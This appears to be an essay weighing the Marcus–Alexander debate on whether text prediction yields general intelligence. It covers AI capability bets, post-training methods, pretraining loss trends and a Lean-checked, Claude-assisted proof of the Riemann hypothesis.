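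The agents couldn't simply translate the articles, because some of the content was wrong. Most of the errors were minor, but 34 departures from the published record were noteworthy. They raise a question that a reader had asked Marcus under his letter to Musk, which was whether an AI would succeed if it produced a good proof that differed from the one in the text. A strict judge could refuse to count that as conversion. But an incorrect step has no correct formal version, so a system that repairs it has done something harder than the task requires.

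Marcus has more grounds to dispute whether the proofs were "arbitrary." Both theorems are famous and have been explained in print for decades, and Axiom's staff directed the work. In November, Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* added a reference work on algebraic geometry of about 7,500 pages, which broadens the evidence but still isn't a sample of ordinary papers. *AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026) comes closer, with 341 theorems from 24 advanced sources. The agent receives a written proof and must build whatever definitions and intermediate results are missing from Lean's library. Success depended more on the ability to build those missing parts than on the branch of mathematics.

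Marcus and Brundage had already removed much of this difficulty by easing their task. In a footnote that followed a discussion between the mathematician Daniel Litt and Ernest Davis, they limit the test to proofs that rely on theorems and definitions already in formal libraries, or reachable within some number of extra pages that they had not yet set. The libraries have since grown enormously. But the footnote also requires success on all 20 of 20 papers. A system that converts 95% of papers would pass only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). It would need a success rate of about 97% to have an even chance of passing.

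The task as Marcus described it in 2022 is now very nearly done, three years before his deadline. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) call AI "remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally". They worry that hasty formalisation could do lasting damage to mathematics, a concern about quality that neither bet covers.

### Rulings on the other tasks

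For the code task, much depends on how "reliably" and "bug-free" are interpreted. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed half the time on easy-to-check software engineering tasks that would take a person years, but that for 90% reliability the tasks would have to be more like hours or days long. Brundage could cite the size of the programs, while Marcus could cite how much shorter the tasks are at 90% reliability than at 50%. "Bug-free" is also a strict standard. If a programmer averages one mistake per 10,000 lines, a program of that length has no mistakes only about 37% of the time.

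Brundage could also argue that the Fermat proof is 13 million lines of code that a computer has checked. Marcus could answer that its specification was a precise mathematical statement, whereas the task calls for a description in ordinary language, and the hard part of most software is working out what the customer wants.

*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) forecasts with 80% confidence that by the end of the year, AI without special training will play Pokémon or a similarly difficult game at least as well as a typical ten-year-old. Success would be only partial evidence for the bet, because people have written a great deal about Pokémon and the bet requires AI to play almost any new game.

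The discovery task became a practical question in November 2026, when Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, listed it as a claimed proof on 20 November, the day of its release. The Lean community certified the proof as correct the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Marcus could argue that there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics and that proving a conjecture most mathematicians already believed doesn't shift a paradigm. Brundage could reply that "Nobel-calibre" describes the quality of a discovery, and that few results in any science rank higher. Brundage's argument is stronger. Marcus's stronger objection is that the task requires little or no human involvement, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, guided the approach,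 as Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

No one can judge Alexander's predictions about AGI until most people agree that AGI exists. In a 2026 discussion on Astral Codex Ten, a commenter responds to what appears to be Alexander's own estimate of a 25% chance that AI will be intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027. Marcus has more recently predicted that pure language models will still make stupid mistakes in 2029. That prediction had even odds in March 2026 on the prediction market in Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*.

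| Condition | Evidence | Source | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better language model, by Marcus's admission, before 2030 | AI often completes massive software tasks | Redwood Research | Met in substance |
| Few or no embarrassing errors before 2030 | Even odds that stupid errors persist in 2029 | Manifold | Open |
| Alexander's three predictions about AGI | 25% chance of AGI by 2027 | Astral Codex Ten | Can't yet be judged |
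| Human-superior AGI by the end of 2025 | The same estimate, made in 2026 | Astral Codex Ten | Missed, as Marcus predicted |
| Novels, 2029 | 99% forecast in January 2025 | Metaculus | Expected; no ruling |
| Bug-free code, 2027 and 2029 | Large programs, much weaker at high reliability | Redwood Research | Disputable |
| Arbitrary proofs, 2027 and 2029 | Fermat and the finite simple groups | Anthropic; Axiom | Nearly met; no ruling on 20 papers |
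| New video games, 2027 | 80% forecast for Pokémon by the end of 2026 | *Hurtling through 2026* | Open |
| Nobel-calibre discovery, 2027 | Riemann hypothesis | Quanta Magazine | Disputable |
| Three of Marcus's five tasks, 2029 | 96% forecast in January 2025 | Metaculus | Open |
| Eight of the ten tasks, 2027 | 17% forecast in January 2025 | Metaculus | Open |

The remaining tasks are films, cooking, biographies, legal briefs, prize-worthy books and screenplays. They have no official verdict either, because Musk's bet never had a judge and Brundage's panel is to decide what is feasible by the end of 2027. The vaguest standard is "Pulitzer-calibre". Brundage could defend a ruling based on blind comparisons with recent winners, while Marcus could insist that critics judge the book as a whole, over time.

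### Embarrassing errors and new abilities

Alexander's 2019 argument requires a system to show some new ability, and Marcus's requires it to stop making embarrassing errors. One system can meet both requirements or neither, because they concern different parts of its performance. To show a new ability, a system only has to improve from almost no success to a useful success rate on one kind of task, whereas avoiding embarrassing errors takes a success rate close to 100% on every kind of everyday question.

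A model that learned to prove new theorems and could always keep track of where a set of keys was in a story would satisfy both men. They would both be disappointed if a model ten times the size of its predecessor gained no new abilities and still made mistakes about the keys. GPT-3's results were mixed. It could add two-digit numbers, which the smaller versions mostly couldn't, but it still got the location of the keys wrong, placing them in the narrator's purse.

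People make the confusion worse by searching for striking examples. Suppose a model solves 1% of the unsolved problems that people give it and gets 1% of everyday questions absurdly wrong. An admirer who tries 300 problems has a 95% chance of seeing at least one solved (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), and a critic who tries 300 everyday questions has the same chance of finding at least one absurd error. Both can then publish true examples that don't contradict each other.

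Alexander's prediction about embarrassing errors also mixes two standards: whether the model avoids such errors, and whether its average score might beat a ten-year-old's, as he suggested. A child might get 90 questions out of 100 right and miss only hard ones. A model might get 97 right but say in one of its wrong answers that a dead cow will recover. The model would have the higher score, but it would also have made a mistake that the child would laugh at. Alexander and Marcus would need to agree before the test whether that answer only lowers the model's score by a point or makes the model fail outright.

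## Are the AI systems of 2026 a test of the 2019 claim?

OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict text. In 2026 the leading AI companies also train their models in other ways and connect them to other software, so an impressive result from one of these systems could support either of two claims about prediction, or just count against a third:

- Prediction is enough: a program trained only to predict text will become generally intelligent if it is large enough.
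- Prediction is the main ingredient: most of the ability comes from learning to predict, and other methods bring it out.
- Prediction is a dead end: it contributes little to general intelligence at any size.

When Alexander called GPT-2 a step toward general intelligence, he was denying that prediction is a dead end. He imagined a program that could prove P != NP after learning by prediction alone, but he gave it near-infinite data and computing power, so he never claimed that prediction would be enough for a program people could build. By February 2026 he was close to calling prediction the main ingredient. On Astral Codex Ten he compared AI companies to evolution, which gave animals ways to learn because their genes couldn't hold everything they needed to know. Companies likewise gave AI learning algorithms, and he called next-token prediction the most powerful of them.

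Marcus denied that prediction is enough, or even the main ingredient, because he thought understanding needed explicit symbols and rules. He came close to calling the approach a dead end when he compared it to a house on a rotten foundation. But the hybrids he favours contain neural networks, and in 2022 he allowed that a language model might be one part of a larger system.

Gwern had stated the middle position in 2020, calling text prediction "not the whole picture, but a big part" of general intelligence. Gwern was using LeCun's analogy, in which learning from raw data is the cake, learning from labelled examples is the frosting, and reinforcement learning is the cherry. So at least one prominent supporter of scaling expected additions to text prediction before companies made most of them.

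### What did companies add?

Companies now call the prediction stage pretraining. One of the earliest additions was training on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network learns to give each answer a score r that fits their choices:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A lead of one point means people prefer A about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points means 88%. Software then adjusts the language model so it writes answers with higher scores. This is a new training signal, because the score depends on what people like and not on which word came next on a web page.

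Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers uses a different signal. In one common version, the model makes several attempts at a maths problem and a program marks each one 1 if it is right or 0 if it is wrong. Training makes each attempt more or less likely in proportion to its mark minus the average mark. If two of eight attempts are right, the average mark is 0.25, so the right ones get a weight of +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25.

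If all eight attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. A model with a 5% chance of solving the problem will succeed at least once in eight attempts about 34% of the time (1 − 0.95⁸), but a model with a one-in-a-million chance almost never will. Pretraining therefore has to make the right answer at least slightly likely before this method can work. Raschka (2026) similarly writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining gives the model knowledge, later training lets it use that knowledge, and the software around it lets it apply the knowledge to tasks.

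Models also learned to write out long reasoning before they answer, whereas GPT-2 had to start its answer immediately. A model that writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before a 50-token answer does roughly a hundred times as much computation on the question. This is also a form of scaling, but the extra computation happens when the model answers rather than when it is trained. Reinforcement learning trains the model to use the kinds of reasoning that lead to right answers.

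Tools are the addition closest to what Marcus wanted. The model writes a short program or a step of a proof, ordinary software runs or checks it, and the result is added to the model's input. Code interpreters and proof checkers are fully symbolic systems, with explicit variables and rules that people wrote. However, they are outside the network, and the model still has to produce the input they work on.

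Teams of agents mostly add scale, because many copies of a model work on parts of a job at once. But they also need some organisation. In the Fermat project, copies of Claude lost track of the work until people gave them a shared map of the theorems.

### How much of the progress came from prediction?

In November 2026 OpenAI published figures that help separate the effect of prediction from that of the additions. Its chief scientist, Pachocki, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the many methods in modern AI are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence of a trained predictor. He also describes the predictor as a compressor, which is mathematically the same thing. The better the model predicts a text, the fewer bits the text takes to store. A token given probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so a token with a probability of one in eight takes three bits and one with a probability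 of one in two takes one.

Pachocki's figures give the average loss of 13 models on code from OpenAI's own projects that the company had kept out of their training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. Prediction then began improving quickly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) estimate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Those rates correspond to perplexity falling by about 2% and 14% a year.

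The flat period may partly be an illusion. OpenAI changed its list of tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures don't correct for this. If a new list covers the same code in 10% fewer tokens, the loss per token rises by 11% even though the model predicts the code as well as before. OpenAI also admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text. But the correction would have to be very large for better prediction to explain most of the gains of those three years.

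In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov makes another estimate, using models that anyone can download. He measures ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Among reasoning models whose underlying models predicted text equally well, scores rose 52% as fast as for the best open models overall, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. Improvements outside pretraining therefore account for roughly half the pace of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that the figure applies to the leading companies' private models.

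These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that prediction alone produced the systems of 2026. They fit better with the idea that prediction was the main ingredient, although "main" is a strong word if its share is about half. There may not be a precise share, because reinforcement learning needs a predictor that sometimes succeeds, so the later methods would have contributed much less without good pretraining.

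The word "scaling" has also become harder to use. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress, meaning better ways of turning computation into ability. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and co-wrote the 2020 paper on scaling laws that Gwern relied on, so he has no obvious reason to play down the importance of size. He still thinks computing power may be the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to find better methods.

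Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Gwern gives GPT-3's training as 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, so most of the 2026 models used less than about 320 times as much computation. If better algorithms tripled the value of computing every year, as Alexander's review of the Bio Anchors forecast suggests, six years of improvement would multiply it by 3⁶, or 729. This rough comparison suggests that better algorithms contributed more than additional computation, which is also Kaplan's view.

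Some of the progress came from better text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of public training methods and public text collections from several different years, then scored them on ten fairly easy tests. From 2019 to 2025, better data made training 12 times more efficient, while better model designs and methods made it 3.7 times more efficient. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, ten million times fewer than 10²⁶, so the balance may differ in large models.

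Marcus can fairly say that nobody reached the systems of 2026 just by making GPT-3 bigger. But this doesn't show that scaling alone would have failed, because companies had cheaper ways to improve their models and no reason to test it. Most of their changes also left the network learning from data, without the built-in categories and rules that Marcus thought it needed.

### The Riemann hypothesis and Alexander's prover

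The proof that Levent Alpöge released on 20 November 2026 is the nearest real event to Alexander's thought experiment. The Riemann hypothesis concerns how closely a smooth curve follows the number of primes. Let π(x) be the number of primes up to x, and let li(x) be a standard estimate of it, the area under the curve 1/ln t from 0 to x. The hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that, for every x from 2,657 upwards,

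|π(x) − li(x)| < √x ln x / 8π

where the π on the right is the usual 3.14159. Up to one million there are 78,498 primes and the estimate is about 78,628. The error is about 130, well inside the limit of 550. Computers had checked enormous ranges of numbers, but nobody had proved that the limit always holds.

Alexander's prover resembles this case in one important way, since Claude contains a network that learned mainly by predicting text and writes one token at a time, and Claude helped produce a proof that was in nobody's training data. Alexander's correspondent had called GPT-2 a pattern matcher that blends the internet. That description may still be accurate in some sense, but a program that fits it can plainly do more than rearrange what people have already proved.

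The most obvious difference is the human's role. Alexander imagined someone typing in the conjecture and waiting. Alpöge, an expert in number theory, worked with Claude for months, by Marcus's account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's description of the work. Alpöge says he combined two ideas in a simplified setting and steered the search to a similar situation in the real problem, and "then Claude began to leave me in awe".

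His main example concerns a method that the mathematician Stepanov had used on a related problem about polynomials. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting each zero as many times as it is repeated. If it has zeros at N points, each repeated m times, then mN ≤ D, so N is at most D/m, and more repetition gives a tighter limit. This is hard to apply to whole numbers because mathematicians detect repeated zeros by taking derivatives, and a whole number has no obvious derivative.

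Alpöge and Claude used a chain of operations called theta lifts, each of which serves as one repetition. For a weighted count of the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X, or about 1,000 lifts for a count up to one million. Alpöge thought this suggestion would astonish mathematicians. By his account, he found the right place to look and Claude contributed much of what they found there.

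Other recent results needed less guidance. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises Quanta's contrast between Alpöge's months of work and the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Those results are closer to Alexander's picture in this respect, though none was as famous.

Another difference is that Lean checks the proof, whereas Alexander's program had only its own predictions to rely on. Small errors add up in a long proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the main theorems depend on 1,484,729 declarations, which are Lean's definitions and proved statements. If a writer made an average of one mistake per million declarations, the chance of getting them all right would be about 23%. A checker finds each mistake so that the writer can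 try again.

Claude's training also went beyond prediction, which answers the objection that a perfect predictor would copy human mistakes. Reinforcement learning raises the average reward,

Σ q(x) r(x)

where q(x) is the probability that the model writes answer x, and r(x) is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. The sum is highest when the model writes only answers that pass, including answers that no person has ever written. Alexander was right that a program could get from predicting words to proving new theorems, but the program that did it had also learned from being right and wrong.

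His own example, P versus NP, was still open in late November. According to Mowshowitz, a prediction market's odds of someone settling it before 2028 rose from 5% to above 50% after the Riemann proof, which he considered an overreaction. The Riemann proof had itself surprised forecasters, who a week earlier had expected it around 2035. Gwern's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) had already named automated theorem proving as a candidate for a sudden jump, citing language models that could code and knew some mathematics, written reasoning, search and growing computing power. That forecast also treated prediction as one part of a larger system.

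### Do the tools vindicate Marcus?

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, published two days after the release, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that people were misreading it. As far as he could tell, current AI could not have found the proof without Alpöge. He also stressed that the proof depended on Lean, which he called a special-purpose symbolic system, and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics built over several years by hundreds of people or more.

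Marcus doesn't use the word "neurosymbolic" in the post, but a neural network working with Lean fits the term as he has long used it. It also fits his 2022 proposal to count a language model inside a larger symbolic system as a paradigm shift. On that definition he has a good case. Where companies needed millions of steps without an error, they gave the network a program with explicit rules, which seems to be more than a minor convenience.

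The obvious reply is that the network does the reasoning and Lean only checks it. Lean can fill in some routine steps, but it had no way to suggest a chain of theta lifts. Alpöge's statement also suggests this, since he describes discovering the proof with Claude and then says that they "also formalized" it. In August 2026 Claude had found another new result about the zeta function, the subject of the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic says that Claude found it as a by-product of being asked to work on the hypothesis itself, and that Claude and a staff member produced the Lean version afterwards.

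Claude has also changed where the symbols come from. The Riemann proof alone is about 17 million lines of Lean. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) thinks this is probably more than all the Lean people have ever written. People built the rules and the library, as Marcus says, but a network wrote most of the symbols in this proof. Marcus had argued in *The Algebraic Mind* that the common networks of the time lacked the means to handle rules and variables reliably. A network that writes valid Lean on this scale must handle them fairly well, whether or not it does so as he proposed.

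The reply goes too far if it assumes that Lean only checks the final answer. Lean can also guide a search by rejecting bad steps early, and a company can use it to mark answers during training, in which case symbolic rules help shape the network itself. The public accounts don't show how much of either happened here. A fair test would give the same model the same problem with and without Lean, and then give Lean to a weaker model.

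Some of Marcus's other complaints quickly became outdated. He objected that the proof ran to 250,000 pages and was "hardly elegant", but three days later there was a version of about 76,000 lines of Lean, more than 200 times shorter, which Rubinstein also confirmed. Marcus also compared the result to the chess computer Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 and led to little else. But Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude also writes software and answers questions about everyday life.

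His best point is that checkable methods help more in mathematics than elsewhere, which he says he predicted in 2024. He doubts that Lean will be much use in biology, business or robotics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI whom Mowshowitz quotes, largely agrees about where these methods work but is alarmed by it. He expects them to work for anything that people can definitely test, including improving AI.

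No one can put a story about keys into Lean and ask where the keys are. Someone first has to turn the story into symbols that record the pub, the walk home and what the narrator left behind. Lean could then check whether the conclusion follows from the symbols, but not whether the symbols match the story. Translating the story correctly still depends on understanding ordinary language, which Marcus had found missing in GPT-2.
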